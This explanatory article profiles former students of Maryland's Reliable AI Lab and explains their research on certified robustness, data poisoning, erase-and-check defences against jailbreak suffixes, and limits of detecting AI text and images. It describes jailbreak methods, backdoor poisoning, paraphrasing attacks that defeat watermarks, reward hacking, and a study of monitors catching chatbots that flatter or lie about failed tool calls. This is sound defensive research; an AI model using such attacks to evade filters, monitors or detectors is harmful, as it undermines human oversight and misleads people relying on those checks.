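# Soheil Feizi's former students and the influence of Maryland's Reliable AI Lab

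## The lab, its former members and where they went

Soheil Feizi, an associate professor, directs the Reliable AI Lab, a research group in the computer science department of the University of Maryland, College Park. The group studies how machine-learning models fail, whether by accident or through deliberate attack, and how much anyone can guarantee about them in advance. Much of its work concerns when a proof can establish how a model will behave under attack, and whether people can tell AI-generated text and images from human work.

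Alexander Levine, Aounon Kumar, Sahil Singla, Mazda Moayeri, Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and Cassidy Laidlaw worked on these questions with Feizi. The first five earned their doctorates in the group. Laidlaw was a Maryland undergraduate who published with Feizi and went elsewhere for a doctorate.

Feizi studied at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and then at MIT, finishing a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science in 2016. Feizi did postdoctoral research at Stanford and moved to Maryland in 2018, according to a 2026 conference biography, AI Engineer's *Soheil Feizi*. In June 2026, the Reliable AI Lab's *Advising* page listed twelve current doctoral students and eleven graduates, the earliest from 2022. Feizi now describes a wider programme than the two questions above, including interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), machine unlearning (removing what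 a model has learned from particular data) and the reliability of AI agents.

RELAI, which Feizi founded in 2024 and where he is chief scientific officer, also works on agents. Its focus is continual learning, in which an agent keeps improving after its release. A change that fixes one mistake can break something that used to work. As AI Engineer describes RELAI's approach, engineers turn a failure into a test they can replay, with simulated users and real or mock tools. They then look for the smallest lasting change that fixes the failure, whether in the model's weights, its prompts and workflow, or its stored memory, and treat the agent's earlier successes as constraints on the search. RELAI calls this "verifiable", but it checks changes by running tests, which provide a much weaker guarantee than the kind of proof the lab's students worked on.

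### Adversarial examples, threat models and certificates

A toy program sorts photographs into day and night. Each photograph is a ten-by-ten grid of pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The program adds up the hundred brightness values and labels the photograph "day" if the total is 50 or more. One daytime photograph has a total of 53.

Now someone darkens every pixel by 0.04. The total drops by 4, to 49, and the program outputs "night", although a person would hardly notice the change. The darkened photograph is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong.

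The threat model is the set of changes the attacker is assumed to be allowed to make, and it has to be stated. For example, a threat model might limit the total size of the changes across all pixels, called the L1 norm, to 3. This rules out the attack just described, which adds up to 4. No attack within the limit can succeed, because a total of 53 can fall no lower than 50, which still counts as day.

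That short argument is a certificate, a proof that no attack within the threat model can change the model's prediction for a particular input. Levine explains that an ordinary classifier returns only a class, while a certifiably robust one also returns a number called the certified radius. No change to the input smaller than that radius can change the predicted class. Here the radius is 3.

The guarantee is narrow. A photograph that comes to 50.5 has a radius of only 0.5, so each input needs its own certificate. A floodlit stadium at night might come to 70, and the program would wrongly call it day with a radius of 20. An attacker can also always do something the threat model left out. Blacking out a two-by-two square of bright pixels takes up to 4 off the total, which is enough to turn the first photograph into "night". This last limitation motivates a whole part of Levine's 2023 doctoral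 thesis, *Scalable Methods for Robust Machine Learning*, which argues that a certificate holds only for the measure of change it was built on, so a new type of attack needs a new method.

Real image classifiers pass the pixels through millions of learned weights instead of adding up brightness, so nobody can find the worst case by subtraction. Levine's and Kumar's doctorates focused mainly on certificates for models of that size.

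### Six careers

Laidlaw, who studied at Maryland from 2014 to 2018, was the first to leave. The Reliable AI Lab does not list him among its doctoral graduates. His link to the group is a paper with Singla and Feizi, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, which concerns attacks not included in a model's training. Laidlaw was already a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, when it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page says he started there in autumn 2020 and lists his interests as human-AI cooperation, learning human preferences, and robustness against "non-traditional threat models".

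Cassidy Laidlaw has since spent much of his time on the first two of those interests. His ML Anthology publication list includes a 2025 paper on assistance games, in which an AI system has to help a person while working out what that person wants. His April 2025 talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, dealt with systems that score well on a measured goal but badly on the intended one.

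In May 2026, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), with Laidlaw as last author, returned to robustness to the unforeseen, this time for language models. It examined how monitors, which are models that read a chatbot's conversations and flag the unsafe ones, cope with misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. Existing monitors are hard to test for this because their makers have already trained them on vast collections of known failures. The team therefore trained its own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure it had held back, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about a failed tool call.

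With the threshold set to give few false alarms, monitors alone caught 39% of the failures on average. The team then added two detectors that check only whether a conversation differs from the training data. One measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model, and the other measures how far the model's internal activations are from those it produces on familiar text. Together they raised the figure to 45%, which is still less than half but a larger gain than Feng and colleagues got from a monitor with 20 times as many parameters. The detectors can also flag conversations that are unusual but harmless, so the team included Swahili translations of safe conversations in the benchmark to measure this.

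That preprint, dated 26 May 2026, lists Laidlaw's affiliation as Berkeley and is the most recent firm evidence of where he is. The Center for Human-Compatible AI still listed him as a doctoral student in September 2026, but the entry may be out of date. It is unconfirmed whether he has finished the doctorate and, if so, what post he holds.

Sahil Singla received a doctorate from Maryland in 2022. Singla and Feizi designed networks whose layers limit how much a small change in the input can alter the output, which makes it possible to certify their robustness. Singla also studied the features that cause classifiers to make mistakes, first in a 2021 paper with Besmira Nushi, Eric Horvitz and others, and later with Feizi and Moayeri. In October 2025, Singla's web page listed a current post as research scientist at Google DeepMind, working on diffusion models, which make images by starting from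 noise and removing it step by step; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers; and "thinking" language models, which reason before they answer. The page also still listed Singla as a fourth-year doctoral student, so the date of the appointment is unclear.

Alexander Levine finished in August 2023. When Levine began, the only certification technique that worked for large-scale image classification was randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Its certificates usually hold only with high probability because they are based on a random sample. Levine devoted the first part of the thesis to versions that give exact certificates with a finite amount of computation, and the second to other types of attack, including tampering with the training data. In the third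 part, Levine turned from attacks to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, and studied agents that can take on a new goal in each episode.

Levine continued in the direction of that third part. In March 2026 Levine was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, working with Amy Zhang and Peter Stone on reinforcement learning. The main problem is to reduce an agent's noisy, needlessly detailed observations to the small part of the world that its actions can affect, so that it can learn later tasks faster. Levine's STEEL algorithm does this from a single unbroken run of experience, with a proven limit on how much data it needs. Another algorithm, ACDF, repairs an earlier method that can go wrong even with unlimited data. Levine still proves theorems, but they are now about learning correctly and don't involve an attacker.

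Aounon Kumar graduated in December 2023 with a dissertation on certified robustness, advised by Feizi and Tom Goldstein. Kumar lists three papers written with Levine between 2020 and 2023, on image classifiers, reinforcement learning and data that drifts from what a model saw in training. Kumar then became a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard with Himabindu Lakkaraju and worked on defending language models against prompts that get round their safety training. Feizi and Lakkaraju both co-authored the 2024 paper on certifying such defences, so Kumar's connection to Maryland continued after the degree. Another Harvard paper, written with Lakkaraju alone, studied how to manipulate language models into making a product more visible. Kumar's web page still listed the Harvard post in December 2025, but its latest news item was from August 2024, and nothing more recent confirms the position.

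Mazda Moayeri came to Maryland from Harvey Mudd College in September 2020 and finished in 2025. Moayeri's thesis proposal, from December 2023, was titled *Towards Reliable Deep Learning via Efficient Interpretation and Intervention*. Much of the research behind it concerned spurious features, such as a background that a model uses instead of the object itself. Moayeri interned at Meta in the summer of 2023 and at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2024, in a team led by Nushi, Singla's co-author from 2021. The Microsoft project produced an automatic way to find missing skills that a model's overall accuracy doesn't reveal.

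In April 2026, The Org, a third-party staff directory, listed Mazda Moayeri as a research scientist at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The same entry dates Moayeri's work at Meta "from February 2025 to October 2023", which is impossible. Moayeri may well hold this job now, but there is no first-hand confirmation of it.

Vinu Sankar Sadasivan also finished in 2025, having started in August 2021. Sadasivan's thesis, *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy In AI*, covers a wider range of topics than the others. It includes certificates for models that classify a continuous stream of data, attacks on detectors of AI-generated text and images, and a method that can break a language model's safeguards in under a minute on one graphics processor. It also adapts data poisoning, in which an attacker normally corrupts a model through its training examples, to protect people's data. The owners alter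 their own data so that a model trained on it without their consent learns little of use.

During the doctorate, Sadasivan began an internship at Meta's FAIR laboratory in Paris in May 2024, working on watermarks, the hidden patterns that let someone recognise AI output later. In September 2024 Sadasivan became a full-time student researcher at Google DeepMind and worked on jailbreaking multimodal models, which means getting models that handle images or sound as well as text to ignore their safety rules. MLOps Community's *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI* (2025), a page for a talk posted that February, still lists the DeepMind role. Sadasivan expected at the time to graduate in May. In November 2025 Sadasivan's web page still had its text from before graduation, including a notice about being on the job market, and no first-hand source gives a later job.

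### The other graduates

Six more people have earned doctorates in the group. According to the Reliable AI Lab, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and Yogesh Balaji graduated in 2022, Neha Kalibhat and Priyatham Kattakinda in 2024, and Samyadeep Basu and Wenxiao Wang in 2025. The lab does not list their later jobs, and no first-hand account of those jobs has turned up. Two of the six worked directly on Sadasivan's research. Wang co-wrote the papers on detecting AI-generated text and images, and Kattakinda co-wrote the one on fast attacks against language models. Seven of the twelve current doctoral students have also published with Sadasivan, including Mehrdad Saberi, the first author of the paper on image detectors.

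## Provable robustness, from images to training data and prompts

Most of the lab's certificates rely on counting votes. A system answers the same question many times, each time from a different altered or partial copy of the data, and the most common answer wins. The proof establishes the maximum number of votes an attacker could change. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so if the winner leads by more than twice that maximum, no attack within the threat model can change the answer.

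### Randomized smoothing and the size of the image

Randomized smoothing, which the lab adopted from other researchers, usually makes its altered copies by adding random noise to every pixel. If an attacker slightly changes a photograph, noisy copies of the new version look much like noisy copies of the old one. Each class's share of the vote therefore can't change much, and a class with a big enough lead must still win.

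In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact radius for noise that follows a bell curve. If σ is the spread of the noise, p₁ the winner's share of the vote and p₂ the runner-up's, the radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Take σ = 0.5, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and a vote of 99% to 1%. The two positions are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 1.16. This is a straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.

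Smoothing gives much worse results under some other measures of change. The usual measures raise the size of each change to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the L1 norm from the day-and-night example, and with p = 2 it is straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, only the largest single change counts, which suits an attacker who may alter every pixel slightly. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that for p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), or faster, where d is the number of values in the input. The exponent is zero at p = 2, so this bound does not shrink as d grows, but when only the largest change counts it shrinks as 1/√d.

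A photograph at the size commonly used for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. The square root of that is about 388, and 1.16 divided by 388 is 0.003, or roughly three-quarters of one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Image files normally store whole steps, so this certificate covers no change that such a file could store. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the same vote certifies just over five steps.

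A classifier that adds up brightness, like the day-and-night program, shows why. An attacker who raises each of the d values by a small amount ε moves the total by ε × d. The random noise mostly cancels out, so it spreads the total by only about σ × √d. An increase of around σ/√d per value is therefore enough to outweigh the noise.

Changing the type of noise doesn't help much. Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers any symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently and in the same way for each value. In the ImageNet example, no such noise with the same spread can certify more than about 2.3 steps. Stronger noise would raise the limit, but σ would have to grow with √d, and the noise would soon obscure the picture. The theorem applies only to guarantees that rely solely on the shares of the vote, so a proof that also used knowledge of the model's structure could give a stronger guarantee.

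Later researchers tried to reduce the number of dimensions instead. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer and colleagues, 2023) smooths in a low-dimensional projection of the data, which removes statistically unimportant features that an attacker could exploit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower-dimensional spaces, but it certifies straight-line distance, for which Kumar's rate predicts no loss, so it does not overturn the result about the largest single change.

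### Patches: counting instead of sampling

A sticker on a stop sign is a different kind of attack because it changes a small area completely and nothing else. An attack called LaVAN had already reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to zero with a square covering about 2% of the picture.

Levine and Feizi's earlier defence, randomized ablation, showed the classifier only a few randomly chosen pixels at a time. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, it worked best with 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them, so the program could only try a sample, and its certificates had a small probability of being wrong. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), Levine and Feizi replaced the scattered pixels with a single vertical band, which has so few possible positions that the program can try them all.

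CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. A band four pixels wide can start at any of the 32 columns, wrapping round at the edge, so the classifier votes 32 times. A patch five pixels wide overlaps 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of these bands. At worst, all eight votes switch from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner loses eight and the runner-up gains eight. A lead of 16 is therefore enough to guarantee the result if ties go to the winner, and 17 if they go to the runner-up. The program breaks ties in favour of the lower class number. It needs no random sampling, so the certificate is exact.

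With this method, Levine and Feizi certified correct answers for 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against any 5 × 5 patch, up from 30.3% with the previous certified defence. Accuracy without an attack was 83.8%, compared with 47.8% for the older method. Part of the gain came from trying every band instead of sampling bands at random, which added nearly seven percentage points in a separate comparison. On MNIST, though, the older method certified more images.

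The result for ImageNet was much weaker. The method certified 13.9% of images against patches of 42 × 42 pixels, and its ordinary accuracy was only 44.6%. The proof also does not cover a faint change spread over the whole picture, because such a change affects every band.

Singla's certificates rely on limiting how much each layer of a network can magnify a change, rather than on noise or votes. If no layer can magnify a change, the whole network can't either, and the lead of the top score over the next one, divided by √2, is a certified radius. The limits must be tight, because a limit of 2.1 per layer compounds to nearly 8 trillion over 40 layers. But layers that shrink changes also weaken the signal that trains the network. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, therefore built layers that preserve the size of a change, as a rotation does. They used the fact that if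 a matrix equals minus its own transpose, its exponential always preserves size. Twelve terms of the exponential's series brought the error below three parts in a million. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network reached 76.4% accuracy and certified 61.9% of images at a radius of 36/255, against 69.8% and 52.1% for the best comparable layer. That radius is small, equal to changing one colour value in one pixel by 36 steps.

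### Deep Partition Aggregation: votes against poisoned data

The same counting argument works when an attacker corrupts the training examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave what they described as the first certificates for individual predictions against general data poisoning, meaning any limited number of insertions and deletions. The method, DPA for short, has three steps:

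1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a number, assigns the example to one of k parts. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k.
2. The program trains a separate model on each part.
3. All k models classify the new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

The hash has to depend on the example alone, so that inserting or deleting an example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote. If the program instead assigned examples to parts by their order in the dataset, one insertion near the start would shift every later example and could alter every model. Training must also produce the same model every time it runs on the same data, so the program sorts each part and fixes the random seed before training.

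Suppose 250 models vote, 150 of them for "cat" and 90 for "dog", with the other ten scattered. Each inserted or deleted example can at worst turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which cuts the lead of 60 by two. After 30 changes the vote could be tied at 120. DPA gives ties to the lower-numbered class, so the certificate covers 30 changes if that class is "cat" and 29 if it is "dog". Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the certificate covers only 15 or 14 altered examples, respectively.

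More models allow larger certificates, but each model then learns from less data. The results of Levine and Feizi show what this costs:

| Benchmark | Models | Accuracy of the vote, no attack | Average accuracy of one model | Changes certified for at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
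| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | none |

With 3,000 models on MNIST, each model is trained on about 20 digits and is wrong half the time, but their combined prediction is right on 93% of test images. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples. A guarantee against nine changes covers only about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which isn't much protection for anyone who collects pictures from the open web.

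DPA does better against an attacker who can change only the labels, because each model can then learn from all the images without their labels and use only the labels in its own part of the data. This version certified at least half of CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with 89% accuracy.

The guarantee extends to many backdoor attacks, in which poisoned training data teaches a model to respond to a hidden mark on later inputs. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that the mark must not fool the models when the training data is clean. A sticker that fools the models without any poisoning is an ordinary adversarial example, and DPA offers no proof against it.

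Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) found in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that DPA's proof can overestimate the effect of poisoning. The proof assumes that each poisoned example moves a vote from the winning class to the runner-up, but the affected model may already have been voting for the runner-up, in which case the attacker gains nothing.

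Finite Aggregation uses this by splitting the data more finely and giving each piece to several models. On CIFAR-10, one version trained 1,600 models instead of 50. Each model still learned from about a fiftieth of the data, and each example was used to train 32 models. The proof can now use those 32 models' votes. If 20 vote for the winner and 12 already vote for the runner-up, poisoning that example can switch only 20 votes to the runner-up.

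This raised the certified share of CIFAR-10 test images from 46.4% to 50.3% against ten changes, and of MNIST test images from 77.1% to 80.2% against 300. Ordinary accuracy stayed almost the same, but Wang and colleagues had to train 32 times as many models, or 38,400 for MNIST.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any learning method can withstand. If the conjecture is right, both DPA and Finite Aggregation come within a constant factor of that limit, provided their individual models learn from as little data as possible. Better certificates would then depend mainly on models that need fewer examples, with little left to gain from better voting methods.

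### Erase-and-check: a certificate for prompts

An attacker can get a language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse by adding a string of gibberish. The gibberish can be longer than the request itself, so limiting how noticeable the change can be doesn't help.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, instead limited the number of added tokens (words or word fragments). Their defence, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a model that labels text harmful or safe. To protect against up to 20 tokens added at the end, erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to the last 20. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

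Suppose the filter recognises a request as harmful, and an attacker adds seven tokens to it. When the program erases those seven tokens, the original request remains and the filter flags it. One flagged version is enough, so no majority is needed. This works whichever tokens the attacker chose and however long the search for them took. Erase-and-check is therefore at least as accurate on harmful requests under attack as the filter is on plain ones.

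The Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper in 2024. In its final results, a filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of harmful requests, and DistilBERT, a smaller model the team trained for the task, caught all 120 test requests. These detection rates are also the certified rates. When the DistilBERT filter ran without erasing, a 20-token attack designed against it got every harmful request through.

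This protection makes false alarms on harmless prompts more likely, since the filter could wrongly flag any version it checks. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would flag 1 − 0.99²¹ of safe prompts, or about 19%. But in practice, Kumar and colleagues correctly passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The versions of a prompt overlap heavily, so errors are unlikely to be independent, and the team had also trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts.

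Running time is a bigger obstacle when the added tokens could be anywhere. If they form one block, the program has to try every position as well as every length, but DistilBERT still needed only 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the attacker can scatter them, the program must try every combination. Four scattered tokens took 4.6 seconds per prompt and six took 28. The team also designed faster methods that check only some of the shortened prompts. One caught more than 90% of attacked prompts while checking 30% of the shortened ones, but these methods don't provide a provable guarantee.

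Erase-and-check guarantees nothing for harmful requests that the filter misses even without an attack, and Llama 2 missed 8% of them. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request, translates it or replaces words, because erasing tokens then never recovers the original. This is a serious gap, since rewording is an obvious thing to try. Kumar and colleagues named certificates for changes to the request itself as a direction for future work.

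### How other researchers used the methods

Later work builds most clearly on the patch defence. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) kept Levine's scheme of voting on partial images but used a vision transformer to do the voting. A vision transformer handles a picture as a set of small squares, so it can skip the blank ones. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), the combination certified considerably more images than Levine's compute-heavy original, ran faster and lost little accuracy on unaltered images.

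Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, used a method that closely resembles DPA but divides up features instead of examples. In a table of customer records, one model might use only the columns on income and another only those on location. A corrupted column then affects only one model, whether the corruption happens during training, afterwards or both. This gives a single guarantee against poisoning, backdoors and altered inputs, which is useful when an organisation buys its columns from different suppliers and one of them is compromised. Hammoudeh and Lowd also compared their method with Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation and obtained larger guarantees.

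*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, ICLR 2025) has a looser connection. The researchers wanted to guarantee that a chatbot for one purpose, such as medical questions, would stay on its subject whatever the prompt. Their method, VALID, adapts earlier work on preventing copyright violations. They cite erase-and-check as a contrast because its guarantee covers changes to a particular prompt, while VALID's covers every possible prompt.

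In VALID, a large model drafts an answer, and a much smaller guide model, trained only on the permitted subject, calculates how probable that answer is. If the large model rates the answer far more probable than the guide does, the system discards it. After a set number of failed drafts, T, the system declines to reply. If the guide gives an N-token answer probability G, the system's chance of producing that answer is at most 2^(kN) × T × G, where k sets how much disagreement between the two models the system allows. The guide never reads the prompt, so an attacker cannot raise this limit by changing the prompt.

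For medical questions, Emde and colleagues got the limit below 1 in 100,000 for every off-topic answer in their test set, while wrongly rejecting 15% of on-topic answers. The score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and to 47.7% at a limit of 1 in 10 billion. These limits apply to one exact answer at a time, but an off-topic reply can have enormously many wordings, whose probabilities add up. The guide also doesn't take the prompt into account, so a chatbot for tax advice might tell someone who asks how often to shower "once a year", because that is a good answer to a question about tax returns.

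All of these figures come from research benchmarks, and none of the papers on DPA, Finite Aggregation, erase-and-check or VALID reports a deployed system that uses the method. Emde and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no existing guardrail for language models offered guaranteed protection against jailbreaks. They had not surveyed what companies run, but companies have good reason to hesitate to adopt these methods, since DPA needs dozens or thousands of models instead of one and erase-and-check runs its filter many times on every prompt.

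## The limits of detecting AI-generated text and images

Kumar's 2020 theorem showed a limit on what randomized smoothing could guarantee. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on telling AI-generated text from human writing. Even the best possible detector must perform worse as a model's writing becomes more like people's.

### The detection theorem

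A detector gives each text a score and flags it as AI-generated if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also raises the false positive rate, the share of human texts the detector flags. AUROC, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

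The theorem links AUROC to the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human writing. For any set of possible texts, there is some probability that a model's text falls in the set and some probability that a human's does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if the model and people write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

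The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is the largest possible difference between the probability that an AI text falls in a given collection of texts and the probability that a human text does. The texts a detector flags at any given threshold are one such collection, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 21% of AI texts.

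The AUROC limit follows from this. Draw a square graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side, both running from 0 to 1. AUROC is the area under the detector's curve. The curve can't rise above the line "false positive rate plus TV", and this line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the square. Two sides of the triangle have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting that from the whole square gives

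AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.68.

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000. If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the best possible detector with a 1% false positive rate catches 210 of the AI essays and wrongly flags 90 honest students, so 30% of the flagged students are innocent. To catch 90% of AI essays at the same false positive rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

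Nobody knows the real TV, because there are far too many possible texts to compare their probabilities directly. Sadasivan and colleagues made a rough estimate by sorting all tokens into five groups and comparing the order in which the groups appeared in web text and in the output of four GPT-2 models. The estimated distance was smaller for larger models, which weakly supports their assumption that better models are harder to detect. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the true distances may be much larger because sorting tokens into groups can only hide differences. A newer chatbot's writing isn't necessarily closer to human writing, since training it to be helpful can make its writing distinctive.

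John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, also at Maryland, raised a more technical objection. Language models choose their words with pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. A model can therefore produce only certain exact texts, and a person would almost never write one of them. On this view, TV is nearly 1 and the theorem rules out very little. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that a detector could use this difference in theory, but could not run in a reasonable time without the seed. They proved nearly the same limit as before for detectors that can run in practice.

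### Tests of text detectors

The team also tested real detectors, including one for a watermark that Kirchenbauer had designed with Tom Goldstein, Kumar's co-adviser. The watermark makes a language model favour words from a "green list" that changes with the preceding word. A detector that can reconstruct the lists counts the green words in a text.

For the main test, a watermarked model continued 1,000 news articles for about 300 tokens each, and the team compared the results with 1,000 human passages of the same length. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 99.3% of the watermarked passages, but only 9.7% after another model had repeatedly paraphrased them. On paraphrased passages of 50 or 100 tokens, the detector did about as well as guessing.

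Paraphrasing is only useful to a cheat if the result is still good. Paid raters judged that 70% of one program's paraphrases preserved the content well and that 89% were well written. For a second program, 83% preserved the content well. But raters could give a good mark for content despite minor factual differences, and only 35% of the paraphrases got a perfect score. One paraphrase about Irish women's football changed wins over Bulgaria and Greece to wins over Spain and Scotland.

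Results varied for detectors that don't need a watermark. DetectGPT checks whether a model assigns a text a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it. Its AUROC on GPT-2 text fell from 0.965 to 0.598 after paraphrasing. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 did better, catching about 92% of the paraphrased passages at a 1% false positive rate. On text from a newer model, Llama 2, it caught only 65% even before paraphrasing. These detectors date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current products.

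The team also found that detectors could falsely attribute human text to a model, which might harm an innocent writer or the model's developer.

Early versions of the paper concluded that detectors were "not reliable in practical scenarios" and called the theorem an impossibility result. The final version, published in a journal in 2025 as *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected? Stress Testing AI Text Detectors Under Various Attacks*, makes narrower claims. Sadasivan and colleagues now accept that detectors work in the settings they were designed for, and describe the experiments as stress tests in the presence of an attacker. They also call the theorem unsurprising, which seems right, since no detector can separate two kinds of writing that don't differ. The disagreement is about how much human and AI-generated text differ, and how much text a detector has to work with.

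### More text and deliberate marks

The main reply came from the same department within weeks. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accepted the formula in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* but applied it to many texts from one source, such as all the posts from a social media account.

Suppose AI and human writing differ only in one trait, which appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.2, and a guess based on a single text is right 60% of the time. With independent texts all from the same source, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time for 11 texts and about 98% for 101. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it. As long as TV isn't zero, detection becomes reliable with enough texts.

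In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. That gain is suspiciously large. If the scores follow bell curves and the second text adds as much independent evidence as the first, the AUROC should rise to only about 0.81, so something else about the set-up probably helped. The other results are more plausible. Several existing detectors improved from around 50% to 90% as they received more text. Paraphrasing reduced performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped.

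Sadasivan and colleagues answered that independent samples are often unavailable. A teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment many times, and the sentences within one essay are related to each other. A person may also edit some of a bot's posts. Chakraborty and colleagues had already extended their theorem to related samples, but detection then requires more samples. In their 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, which shares several authors with the reply, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues also accepted that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. A platform investigating an account with hundreds of posts is much better placed than a teacher with one essay.

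Another way to avoid the problem is to add a watermark, which deliberately makes AI text different from human text. TV can then be close to 1, and the theorem allows nearly perfect detection, as the 99.3% result shows. But if someone rewrites the text, detection depends on the distance between the rewritten version and human writing, which may be small again. Ghosal and colleagues cite later work by Kirchenbauer's team, which found that paraphrasing weakens a watermark without removing it entirely, so detectors can still find it in a long enough text.

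Neither collecting more samples nor watermarking removes the limit for a single short text. There are no other samples to collect, and a watermark helps only if the developer included one and nobody has rewritten the text much. Nobody yet knows how strict the limit is for today's models.

The lab returned to paraphrasing in 2025. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, tested eight detectors on 2,000 AI texts and 2,000 human ones, first with ordinary paraphrases and then with a stronger attack. These are the shares of AI text that six of the detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%:

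| Detector | Original AI text | Ordinary paraphrase | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 detector (large version) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| Green-list watermark | 100.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |

RADAR was trained to withstand paraphrasing, and it caught slightly more paraphrases than originals. But the stronger attack reduced the detection rate by an average of 88% across all eight detectors. GPT-4o rated 87% of the resulting texts 4 or 5 out of 5, but no people judged them.

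The first column may matter more to schools. Three of the four listed detectors that work without a watermark missed at least two-thirds of undisguised AI texts. The exception, MAGE, had an advantage because its developers trained it on the collection the test texts came from. All eight detectors are research tools, and the study doesn't cover the commercial detectors that schools buy.

### Images

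Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to images in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, again with Kumar as a co-author. They proved that anyone can process images so that a detector of faint watermarks must either miss many watermarked images or wrongly flag many ordinary ones. The fainter the watermark, the higher the minimum sum of the two error rates.

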